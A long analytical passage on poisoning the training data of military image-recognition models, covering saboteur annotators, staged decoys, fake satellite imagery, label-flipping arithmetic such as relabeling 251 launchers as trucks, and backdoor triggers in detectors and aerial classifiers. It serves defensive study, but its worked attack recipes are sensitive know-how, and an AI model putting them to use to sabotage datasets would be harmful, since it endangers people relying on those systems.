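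Wikipedia is mostly text, although some of the image datasets include many links to pictures in its articles. Predictable collection could also expose military imagery to poisoning, though this is conjecture. If a developer collects clips from the same social media channels every Monday, an opponent who notices can post a clip on Sunday night and delete it on Tuesday. The developer keeps the file, but a reviewer who later follows the link finds nothing to check. The developer's schedule would be harder to learn than Wikipedia's, which anyone can look up. Collecting at irregular times would make the attack harder, as would waiting a few days to see which posts other people debunk.

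### Crowd workers and insiders

An attacker who wants to set labels directly must be one of the labelers or gain access to their work. Hershkovitz describes two ways to do this. Crowdsourcing platforms give small labeling tasks to large numbers of workers, and a malicious worker can mix false labels with correct ones to avoid suspicion. An employee, contractor or intruder can also add or change examples in the stored dataset.

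The evidence on crowd work is mostly about carelessness. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which Ahler and colleagues found that 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Insincere answers more than tripled between 2018 and 2020. Hershkovitz infers that coordinated adversaries making up only 3 to 5 percent of annotators could significantly change a model's behavior. The figures can't establish this, because unreliable workers make scattered mistakes, whereas saboteurs would deliberately make the same one. It is also unclear how far the figures apply to a military contractor, whose staff are not an anonymous crowd.

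A simple calculation shows what that 3 to 5 percent depends on. Suppose three annotators, assigned at random, label each image, the majority decides, and honest annotators are always right. If a share *f* of annotators are saboteurs, they win the vote with probability

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

Majority voting considerably weakens saboteurs who are scattered among the annotators. If 5 percent of annotators are saboteurs and each image is randomly assigned to three annotators, saboteurs will hold a majority on about 0.7 percent of images, compared with 5 percent if each image had a single annotator. But two saboteurs who can choose which images to label can outvote the honest third annotator every time, and could concentrate on one vehicle class. Influence over which images they label then matters more than the number of saboteurs. Assigning images at random removes this advantage, but it does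 not stop someone with access to the finished labels from changing them.

Hershkovitz also raises the possibility of intelligence operatives placed inside a foreign laboratory or a procurement contractor, which would be ordinary espionage with an unusual aim. For satellite data, MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques, covers false labels, biased sampling and corrupted reference data in space systems, but reports no incidents.

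### Staging a scene for the defender's camera

An adversary can also plant objects for the defender to film. If a drone films an inflatable tank and an annotator labels it "tank", a false example enters the training data through the defender's own people and equipment, without a break-in.

A staged scene could poison the data even if the annotator labels it correctly. An opponent could park real trucks under a distinctive cover, hoping the model will link the cover with trucks. This takes many repetitions, and the opponent has to keep the cover off other vehicles that the defender films. Fooling the annotator instead takes a good decoy and a labeling scheme with no class for decoys.

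A drone crew may turn an opponent's single decoy into many training images. If a drone circles the decoy for two minutes, a developer who keeps one frame per second gets 120 images. These are nearly identical, however, so a developer who removes near-duplicates would keep only a few.

Opponents already stage scenes for overhead cameras. *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet about satellites in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran, lists decoy targets and AI-altered images among the methods of deception. Many satellites pass at predictable times, so an opponent could set up a display for one pass and remove it before the next. Such displays are immediately useful as deception, so they are not evidence of attempted poisoning.

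An opponent who uses decoys rarely learns whether the developer kept the frames, what label the annotator chose, or whether retraining changed the model. The opponent also has to place the decoys where the other side will film them, usually within range of its weapons.

### Cloned reporting chatbots

In Ukraine, impostors have copied the chatbots civilians use to send reports. Chuguiv Gromada's *The enemy is cloning government chatbots*, a notice from a Ukrainian local authority, lists six copies of the eVorog chatbot and attributes them to Russian fraudsters. It says some of the copies don't work, while others steal money or pass data to the enemy. Ukraine's Security Service, the SSU, has reported clones of a chatbot that citizens use to report Russian attempts to recruit them.

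These copies are reportedly meant to collect information. According to Detector Media's *A fake cyberpolice chatbot appeared in Telegram*, Ukraine's National Police had received more than 47,000 messages through its chatbot for reporting the location of Russian equipment when a fake version appeared. The police said the Russians wanted to get those messages instead. A separate Detector Media item says fake versions of the military intelligence chatbot may also aim to misinform citizens and undermine trust in the agency.

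None of this is known to be poisoning. A clone takes reports away from the real service, and the published warnings don't describe one that sends false reports into it. If developers did train on citizen photographs, losing some of them would change the mix of training data, giving the clone's operators a weak influence over which images are selected. The operators would also gain genuine photographs and some idea of what Ukrainians report, which might help them make convincing fakes later, though that is conjecture.

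In late April 2024 Telegram, the private company that hosts these chatbots, blocked several official Ukrainian bots for its own reasons. They included eVorog, so the block cut off one of the state's channels for collecting images. ITC.ua reported that the Russian fakes still worked. The official bots later resumed, according to NikVesti.

### Fake satellite images in circulation

During the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, fake satellite images spread widely. The state-aligned Tehran Times posted two pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025 of a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was AI-generated. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that cars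 were in the same positions in the genuine photo and the fake, and that the fake drew millions of views.

Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite pictures show the damage. A dataset builder who checked only whether the base had been hit would have confirmed the attack and kept a fabricated image of the damage.

Impostors also used the names of real suppliers. An account on X posed as MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite imagery, and posted pictures with the company's watermark. According to DW, one showed a real Qatari refinery with copied plumes of smoke. The real company publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. The Straits Times describes another fake, which supposedly showed that Israeli and American jets had struck an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran, but the scene was invented.

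Fakes had also circulated in 2025, during the four-day war between India and Pakistan and, as EDMO reports, during the June conflict between Iran and Israel, when images of supposedly downed F-35s spread. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) describe real war photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI, which subtly changed what the pictures seemed to show. Someone who does this may only want a sharper photograph, but AI enhancement can invent details on a vehicle, and those details would enter the training data if a developer used the picture.

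These reports show that convincing fakes of military sites reach the open web quickly, with false captions and sometimes a false credit to a supplier. The makers of these images were addressing the public, and none of the reports traces an image into the training set of a military model, so these are not known cases of poisoning either.

Restricting genuine images raises the share of fakes among those still available. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Vantor, another large supplier, blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies had a good reason, which was to keep their images from being used for targeting. But suppose a program collecting pictures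 from the web would normally find 90 genuine images of a base and 10 fakes. If the restrictions leave only 30 genuine ones, the share of fakes rises from 10 to 25 percent.

### Why a locked platform is not enough

A platform such as Avengers Labs controls who can read its data, but the people who could poison that data are mostly not its readers. A company that trains there can't copy the frames, and the ministry checks its owners for ties to Russia. Neither rule applies to the Russian unit that a drone is filming, which can affect what the video shows. Drone crews, annotators and anyone else who handles the video before it enters the dataset can also shape it, whether or not they log in to Avengers Labs.

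Manipulated and AI-generated pictures reached newsrooms through photo agencies in 2026. According to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to other agencies' databases, where newsrooms picked them up. The Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photos after suspecting that some were fakes. DW, Der Spiegel and RTL's Dutch news service had all published SalamPix pictures. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted feeding pictures from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards into the supply chain without disclosing their source.

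The newsrooms had relied on agencies they knew, and German law generally allows them to assume that material from such agencies is authentic. Checking everything themselves would have been difficult, since DW alone receives about 140,000 agency images a day. Baig and Kietzmann found typical AI errors in one picture that supposedly showed a protest in November 2022, more than three years before the agencies acted. The purpose was apparently propaganda rather than data poisoning, but a military buyer of labeled footage is in a similar position to the newsrooms if the seller won't name its sources.

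Restricting access still makes it harder for outsiders to learn a dataset's classes, copy its labeling style or test poison against it. A single stored copy also rules out split-view poisoning, because everyone trains on the same files. But fewer independent people see the images, so fewer could notice a mislabeled batch. More than 100 companies use the Brave1 Dataroom, so a bad batch there could cause the same fault in many of their models.

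## Mislabeled images

Someone who controls the labels can poison a dataset without altering any images. The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which images are mislabeled. Training lowers the average error over all images, so for each kind of object the model tends to learn the label given to most of its examples.

Suppose a model cannot tell the pictures in some group apart, and a share *q* of them have the label "truck" while the rest have "launcher". If the model gives "truck" the probability *p*, its average error on the group is

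average error(*p*) = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This is cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification. It is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by matching the proportions of the labels. Because the model outputs the more likely class, it outputs "truck" once *q* passes one half.

### A rare launcher

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 labeled vehicles in ten classes, 500 are a rare type of rocket launcher. If careless annotators mislabel 2 percent of the vehicles at random, 2,000 labels are wrong, but only about 10 of them are on launchers, far fewer than the 490 launchers labeled correctly. About 220 trucks, tanks and other vehicles are also mislabeled as launchers, but nearly all vehicles of those kinds are still labeled correctly.

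If the annotators make no mistakes but a saboteur relabels 251 launchers as "truck", only 0.25 percent of the labels are wrong, an eighth as many as before. Yet the launcher pictures now have 251 "truck" labels and 249 "launcher" labels. The wrong labels have to be the same, because if the saboteur spread them over the nine other classes, "launcher" would still be the most common label, with 249 against about 28 for each of the others. An outsider who can add pictures but not change existing labels would need to add more than 500 launchers labeled "truck", because all the correct labels remain.

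A model that got every launcher wrong would lose only half a percentage point of overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix of vehicles.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the majority rule for two classes. If a learner's answer for each group depends only on that group's examples, it must pick the group's most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of the labels decides the answer for the whole group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for attackers who add examples. If *n* examples fall into *k* groups, the smallest group has at most *n*/*k* examples, and adding at most that many is enough to change the trained model more often than not. With 100,000 examples and 200 groups, that is at most 500. A more varied dataset of the same size has more groups, so fewer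 added examples are enough.

A neural network does not meet the assumption, because it recognizes all classes with the same internal features. A launcher on a truck chassis has wheels and a cab like those of thousands of correctly labeled trucks, so the model may classify it as a truck even when fewer than half the launcher labels are wrong. It may take more wrong labels to cause this error if the launcher has an unmistakable shape. Large networks can also memorize poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on clean ones, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a network might memorize 251 wrong labels and still identify new launchers correctly.

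### Scattered errors

Neural networks tolerate a lot of random labeling error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled copies to a fixed set of correctly labeled images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still exceeded 90 percent accuracy with 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, accuracy stayed above 85 percent with 10 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one.

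Counting votes helps explain the digit result. Of 100 random labels spread over ten digits, about 10 are right by chance. With the original correct label added, the right digit narrowly leads, with about 11 votes to about 10 for each wrong one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, provided that the errors are spread evenly and make up less than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels for *K* classes. With ten classes the limit is 90 percent, just above the roughly 89 percent of labels that were wrong in the digit experiment.

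Rolnick and colleagues also tested label errors that favored particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. This bias did little harm until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

These findings give a military developer only limited reassurance. In the experiments, errors come from a random process, not an opponent. Noisier data also requires more clean examples. To reach 90 percent accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean images when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. A class with a few hundred pictures does not have that many.

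### Concentrated errors

Jagielski and colleagues tested subpopulation poisoning, which targets one kind of example, on networks that share features. Their attacker can only add examples, does not see the training set, and has a separate collection of similar data. To find target groups, the team either used existing annotations, such as age, or used a network's internal representations to sort images into 100 clusters. The attacker then adds images from one group, all with the same wrong label.

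In the most relevant test, the team fine-tuned VGG-16, a network already trained on a large public image collection, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding 126 images, about 0.5 percent of the training set, raised the error rate on the worst-affected group of images by 74 percentage points. Accuracy on all other images fell by little more than one point on average.

| Wrong labels added per correct label in the group | Majority rule predicts | Accuracy lost, worst group | Accuracy lost, average of ten worst groups |
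|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No loss | 43 points | 21 points |
| 1 | A tie | 74 points | 52 points |
| 2 | Total loss | 74 points | 51 points |

The majority rule fails at both the lowest and highest doses. The worst groups lost a good deal of accuracy at the lowest dose, even though two thirds of the labels were still correct. No group fell to zero accuracy at the highest dose, even though wrong labels outnumbered correct ones two to one. The table shows only the worst 10 of 100 groups, so a typical group did better than it suggests.

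An opponent who wants to hide a particular vehicle may not find it an easy target. In face images, the annotated groups were harder to poison than the clusters. With two mislabeled images for every correctly labeled one, the five worst-hit annotated groups lost an average of 19 points of accuracy, while the five worst-hit clusters lost 34. Not knowing the victim's model weakened the attack more. When the attacker chose clusters using a different network from the one under attack, the largest loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 74 points to about 16.

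Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on groups that people would recognize, such as faces with a certain hair color, flipping existing labels instead of adding examples. The smallest groups lost little, an average of 4 points on internet comments and 9 points on celebrity faces. For mid-sized groups, the damage depended on the size of the model. One group of 314 comments lost 2 points with the smallest language model and 82 with a larger one.

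Whether group size predicts vulnerability is unsettled. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023), which studied only simple linear models, found that vulnerability differed widely between groups in a census dataset. According to Gupta and colleagues, the paper found no link between vulnerability and group size.

The 500 launchers could therefore be too few to poison reliably, or just enough. They are a whole class, so no other images in the dataset support the correct label, which probably helps the attacker. In the face experiments, the model predicted gender, so the dataset also contained many correctly labeled faces of the same gender as the poisoned group.

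Larger networks were more robust to random errors in Rolnick's experiments but less robust to concentrated ones in the other two studies. A plausible reason is that a larger network can fit each small group more closely, which improves accuracy when most labels in the group are right but reduces it when most are wrong.

### Missing, shifted and misnamed boxes

*Adversarial attacks on object detection systems* (Buhrii, 2023), a master's thesis from the universities of Lviv and L'Aquila, describes the training error of the YOLO detectors as a weighted sum of three parts: the object's class, whether an object is present, and where it is. A false class name corrupts the first part, and a shifted box corrupts the third. A missing box corrupts the second, because training treats an unlabeled tank as background and penalizes the detector for finding it.

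Shifting a box does more harm when the object is small. Developers compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5 to call a detection correct. If a box shifts 10 pixels along a vehicle 100 pixels long, the result is 90/110, or 0.82. On a vehicle 30 pixels long, as a drone might see from high up, the same shift gives 20/40, or 0.5, which only just passes. Shifts in different directions would tend to cancel out, but a detector would presumably learn a shift that always went the same way.

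Datasets that no one has tampered with also contain all three errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) studied ten test sets that give one label to each image or other item. They had an algorithm flag suspicious labels and people check them, and estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled four standard object-detection datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The strict counts below include only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on. All figures are percentages of the original number of boxes.

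| Dataset | Missing boxes, loose count | Missing boxes, strict | Misaligned boxes, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

Part of the loose count reflects different labeling conventions, since KITTI's original annotators deliberately left some regions unlabeled. But small objects account for much of the gap between the loose and strict counts. Vehicles in aerial footage are often small, so even unpoisoned aerial datasets may be missing more boxes than the strict figures suggest.

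The 251 sabotaged launchers would not stand out in such a table. If annotators left them unboxed, they would add 0.25 percent to a rate of missing boxes that is normally 2 to 7 percent. If annotators gave them the wrong class, the rate of wrong classes would still be within the normal range. Skipping an object is also the easiest sabotage to excuse, because honest annotators often do it.

In a test headed "labels' mismatch", Buhrii removed some of the boxes labeling military vehicles rather than swapping their classes. He made 1,128 training images by pasting cut-out pictures of tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and rocket launchers onto satellite and aerial backgrounds, then trained a small YOLO model on them. Performance on a fully labeled validation set hardly changed when 15 percent or even 50 percent of the training labels were missing.

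This is a single student experiment on an easy task. The detector scored almost perfectly when its labels were complete, and Buhrii himself expected larger losses on more complex data. His measure, mean average precision, may also hide some damage because it depends mainly on whether the detector ranks real vehicles above false detections. If missing labels halved its confidence in every vehicle, the ranking and the score could stay the same, while an operator who hides detections below a fixed confidence would see fewer tanks. Buhrii seems to have removed the labels evenly across the data, which leaves the main question open. Elsewhere in the thesis, he tested a backdoor by removing labels only from vehicles with an added mark, and the detector then missed most of the marked vehicles.

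### Labels from an earlier model

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers took an average of 44 seconds to draw a box around a pedestrian in one street dataset. At that pace, drawing a single box in each of the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs would take about 61,000 hours, or 30 years of one person's work. That is a good reason to let an earlier model propose the labels, but the number of its mistakes that end up in the training data then depends on the people who review the labels.

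In the launcher example, suppose the developer trains a model on the 251 wrong labels and the 249 correct ones, and the model follows the majority. It then proposes "truck" for 500 new pictures of launchers. If reviewers correct 150 of these labels, 350 wrong ones enter the dataset, and the share of wrong labels rises from 50.2 percent to 60.1 percent (601 of 1,000) without any further action by the saboteur. For the next model to recover, reviewers must correct slightly more than half of the proposed labels. Correcting 300, for example, leaves 451 wrong labels among the 1,000.

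Reviewers may not correct a wrong label. In a 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared the answers annotators gave with and without a suggested class. They found that a suggestion made annotators more likely to choose that class, most visibly in Pascal VOC and among the kitchen objects in COCO. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI. This is mildly reassuring because KITTI consists mostly of road vehicles, but telling a car from a cyclist is easier than telling a covered launcher from a truck.

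Missing boxes are more likely than wrong labels to go uncorrected. A reviewer who sees "truck" on a launcher has something to correct, whereas a vehicle that the earlier model missed has no box to draw attention to it. The 2025 study tested three software methods that look for label errors by comparing a detector's output with the existing labels, and even the best missed up to 66 percent of the errors. These methods can't find a missing box if the detector also overlooks the vehicle.

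### Sabotage or honest confusion

Honest annotators also tend to make the same mistakes. A launcher under a tarpaulin looks like a truck, and if 60 percent of annotators call it one, a majority vote will produce the wrong label.

Patterns in the errors can raise or lower suspicion of sabotage. Honest confusion should be most common in pictures of blurred, distant or partly hidden vehicles, and many annotators should share it. Wrong labels on sharp, close pictures are more suspicious when they all come from one account or one delivery. But an untrained annotator also makes such mistakes, and a badly worded instruction to label every wheeled vehicle "truck" would produce a one-sided error across a whole team. A careful saboteur could mislabel only the difficult pictures, though this would limit the damage because the clear pictures would keep their correct labels. Having several people relabel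 a picture helps to separate these cases. If ten of eleven say "launcher", the vehicle was not ambiguous, though the original annotator may still have been careless.

The defender can repair the model without knowing why the images were mislabeled. The first step is to count errors separately for each important vehicle type, because 251 bad labels would be hard to notice in an overall rate. The second is to build a test set with enough examples of each type, labeled by people other than the original annotators. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a varied, carefully annotated validation set, but add that the defender has to know which groups an attacker might choose.

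Even a small test set would reveal a large drop in accuracy. Among 30 verified launchers, a model that recognizes 95 percent should miss one or two, and one that recognizes 40 percent should miss about 18. A model that recognizes 85 percent would miss only four or five, and the difference from one or two could be due to chance, so detecting a fall from 95 to 85 percent takes a hundred launchers or more. For a rare vehicle, that might be a fifth of all the pictures the developer has.

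Automatic cleaning can make things worse once the wrong labels are in the majority. Some tools repeatedly remove the training examples on which the model's error is highest. In a constructed example, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 poisoned points to 20 genuine ones, and such a tool discarded genuine points and kept the poison. With the launchers, the 251 mislabeled pictures would agree with the model and the 249 correctly labeled ones would not, so the tool would tend to remove the correctly labeled ones.

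The defender's next checks depend on whether the mislabeling was deliberate. If annotators honestly confused launchers, they need better instructions, and the defender needs to recheck the labels on similar vehicles. A saboteur may have mislabeled anything, so the defender needs to check every label from the same account or supplier, including those for vehicles that nobody would confuse.

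## Images that carry a hidden trigger

The saboteur who relabeled 251 launchers needed enough false labels to outweigh the correct ones, and a test set with enough launchers would have revealed the effect. A backdoor avoids both problems because the trigger appears in neither the clean training images nor the test images.

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), this line of research began with BadNets, an attack that stamped a small visible patch on a modest fraction of the training images and relabeled them. The resulting models remained accurate on clean images but gave the attacker's chosen label when the patch was present.

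### How the shortcut forms

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a target class *y*t, such as "truck". Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, describe how to combine the image and the trigger. Where the trigger covers the image,

poisoned pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × trigger pixel

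and all other pixels stay the same. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how opaque the trigger is. The attacker then puts the image into the dataset with the label *y*t, and the developer trains on it as usual.

A toy model shows why training picks up the trigger. Suppose the gun and tracks of a tank count 4 points against the answer "truck", and the trigger counts *w* points in favor of it. At first *w* is zero. The model's probability for "truck" is

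*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − *w*)) with the trigger, and 1 / (1 + e^4) = 1.8 percent without it

Each training step on a poisoned tank image labeled "truck" raises *w* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, which starts at 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't change *w*. Once *w* reaches 8, the model gives a tank with the trigger a 98.2 percent probability of being a truck, while the probability for a clean tank is still 1.8 percent.

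Training could also reduce the error by giving guns and tracks less weight, but that would raise the error on every clean tank image. Relying on the trigger leaves less total error, so training favors it. A real network has no input that directly indicates whether the trigger is present and must learn to recognize it from pixels, so some triggers work much better than others.

Truong and colleagues trained three network designs on flower photographs and on CIFAR-10, in 180 runs with different triggers and target classes. Attack success varied widely and exceeded 60 percent for several combinations of design and trigger. The choice of trigger had very little effect on accuracy. The models scored about the same on clean and partly poisoned validation images, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

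### The two measures

Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoored model *F*:

clean accuracy = share of clean test images for which *F*(*x*) = *y*

attack success rate = share of trigger-bearing test images for which *F*(*x* with *t*) = *y*t

The second measure should exclude images that already belong to the target class, as Truong and colleagues did. Otherwise, if the target class is trucks and the test set has equal numbers of cars, trucks and tanks, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 33 percent by correctly labelling every truck.

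Truong and colleagues give the poisoning rate as a share of the target class, so their 10 percent is about 2 percent of the whole flower dataset. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) exceeded 90 percent attack success in face recognition with only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000.

### False, missing and invented objects

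Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, proposed four backdoor attacks on object detectors. The attacker publishes a dataset with some altered images and labels and has no access to the victim's training. They tested the attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, with "person" as the target class. The ranges below cover both detectors.

| What the trigger does | Change to the labels | Training images poisoned | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning on clean images |
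|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the detector report an object that isn't there | Add a box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Changes the class of the object that carries it | Rename that object's box | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Changes the class of every object in the image | Rename all boxes | 30% | 47–76% | 14% |
| Makes the object that carries it disappear | Delete that object's box | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

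Making a detector report an object that isn't there is the easiest of these attacks, because the detector only has to recognize the trigger. Making a real object disappear is harder, because the trigger has to cancel out the evidence of the object. Chan and colleagues checked that the trigger wasn't simply covering up the person, and found that clean detectors lost fewer than 5 percent of people when the same pattern was present.

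For the last column, the team trained detectors on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. Backdoors that made the detector invent or miss objects largely survived fine-tuning, while those that made it assign a false class mostly did not. The team thinks this is because the two datasets define some classes differently, which breaks the link from object to false class. More of the backdoor remained where the classes matched better. After fine-tuning, the trigger still made the detector label 38 percent of cars as "person", compared with 5 percent of televisions.

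Truong and colleagues found that a few rounds of training on a small clean set made most classifier backdoors ineffective, although one trigger still worked almost 20 percent of the time in one design. Their clean images came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones. The situation of a military team that fine-tunes a public detector on images of its own vehicles is closer to the BadDet experiment.

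Rare classes were harder to hide. When Chan and colleagues changed the target from "person" to "sheep", the trigger made the detector miss only 37 percent of sheep. Few training images contain sheep, so the poisoning rate also fell to 1 percent. An attacker trying to hide an uncommon launcher would face the same shortage of examples.

### Counting the boxes that remain

A detector can draw two boxes with different classes around one object, but BadDet's success measure for false classes counts only whether the false class appears. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often the detector still found the true class. On COCO, BadDet's attack made each of three detectors assign the false class to more than 99 percent of the objects that carried the trigger, but they still found the true class for 45 to 76 percent of those objects, depending on the detector.

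The screen would then label the same tank as both "truck" and "tank". An analyst might look closer, and a drone searching for tanks might still attack. This would satisfy an attacker who wants to cause confusion, but it may not protect the tank.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable for planting strong backdoors in detectors. Two of their four detectors still drew duplicate boxes when the attacker poisoned every eligible image. Their method adds a training penalty that pushes the detector to drop the true class. On COCO, this left the true class on at most about 3 percent of objects. But the attacker must control the training, as a contractor who delivers a finished model might, so someone who only contributes pictures can't use this method.

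Other recent work gives the trigger wider effects or makes it harder to recognize. *ODPure* (2026) still sorts the outcomes into false, missing and invented objects, but *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes scene-level backdoors that cause all three at once across the whole image. An operator would probably notice such a widespread failure, though perhaps too late if a weapon were already in flight. *DETOUR* (2026) looks for backdoors that work in different positions, at different sizes and from different viewpoints. *CIS-BA* (2025) and *Phantom*, a 2026 conference paper, use interactions between objects as triggers, so no single pattern needs to look out of place.

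### Satellite and aerial images

Published experiments on overhead images mostly concern land use rather than vehicles. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, credit Brewer and colleagues with the first trigger-based backdoor attack on satellite image analysis. Brewer's trigger was a visible white square of 25 by 25 pixels.

Dräger and colleagues designed a trigger to be invisible to people. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and the fine detail needed to restore it. Their method blends the coarse version of a second image into that of the training image, then adds the original detail back. The result looks almost the same as the original to a person because its edges and textures have not changed.

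They compared the attacks on two datasets. UC Merced has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, such as runway, harbor and storage tanks, and AID has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes. They trained on half of each and poisoned 30 percent of the training images, which is 315 for UC Merced and 1,500 for AID. For ResNet18, a common small network, the results in percent were:

| Attack | UC Merced, clean accuracy | UC Merced, errors with trigger | AID, clean accuracy | AID, errors with trigger |
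|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | – | 94.7 | – |
| BadNets patch | 86.7 | 42.4 | 93.4 | 92.5 |
| Brewer's white square | 83.7 | 45.1 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| Image warping | 82.7 | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.9 |
| Wavelet, better version | 93.8 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 97.6 |

The "errors with trigger" columns show what the paper calls attack success rate, which counts any wrong class as a success and so includes ordinary mistakes. On AID, the model poisoned with the warping attack was wrong on 23.2 percent of clean images and 23.9 percent of images with the trigger, so the trigger had almost no effect. The wavelet results are too high for ordinary mistakes to explain.

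The attacker also needs a lot of control over the labels. Each poisoned image gets the label of the next class in the list, so if the classes were in alphabetical order, an airplane in UC Merced would be labeled a baseball diamond. Someone who could relabel 30 percent of a dataset across every class would have simpler ways to damage the model.

Dräger and colleagues also attacked models that assign a class to every pixel, using aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen and satellite images of Zurich. Their wavelet attack with a blended trigger caused models of four network designs to misclassify 85 to 90 percent of pixels. The patch and the white square caused errors in only 9 to 42 percent of pixels, and the 42 percent figure came from a model that had also become much worse on clean images.

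The wavelet trigger exists only in the image file. To use it, the attacker has to alter both the training images and the image that the finished model will examine. The attacker can alter a copy on the web, or conceivably one in a supplier's archive, but not an image that a satellite has just sent to the other side's ground station.

For synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures from radar echoes, *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on a recognition system. The paper simulates evasion using corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong echo, and does not poison any training data. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, report that in evasion attacks, altered radar images tend to fool several models more readily than altered optical images do. Corner reflectors could in principle serve as triggers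 because they are physical objects that show up clearly on radar, but this extrapolates from evasion studies.

BadDet used everyday photographs to test whether a backdoor survives when a model is adapted to a new task. Its result suggests that a backdoor in a foundation model for overhead images could also survive adaptation, most likely when the final task resembles the original one. This is conjecture, because the architectures and training methods of satellite models differ from those of the two BadDet detectors.

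### A trigger that the enemy's camera must see

In war, the attacker rarely controls the files that the enemy's drones produce, so the trigger usually has to be a real object that the camera records well enough for the model to recognize.

The first limit on a physical trigger is its distance from the camera. An object of length *L* at distance *d* spans about *f* × *L* / *d* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a half-meter panel spans 10 pixels at 50 meters, 4 pixels at 125 meters and 1 pixel at 500 meters. Viewing it from 60 degrees to the side halves its apparent width.

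Dunnett and colleagues made the trigger a tenth of the object's shorter side and discarded any trigger smaller than 4 pixels, which rules out objects narrower than 40 pixels. At UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel, a tank about 3.5 meters wide is only about 12 pixels across. A 4-pixel trigger would be 1.2 meters wide at that resolution, and Brewer's square would be 7.5 meters wide, which is wider than the tank.

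The best comparison of pasted and physical triggers uses traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street photographs with pasted triggers, then tested them on other photographs with pasted triggers and on photographs of real signs that carried a physical trigger. The table shows the results, in percentages, for attacks that change only the data and keep the trigger in fixed positions.

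| Detector | False class, pasted | False class, physical | True class still found, physical | Missing object, pasted | Missing object, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93 | 80 | 81 | 59 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96 | 94 | 99 | 4 | 1 |
| DINO | 94 | 80 | 22 | 94 | 70 |
| YOLOv5 | 97 | 82 | 22 | 65 | 36 |

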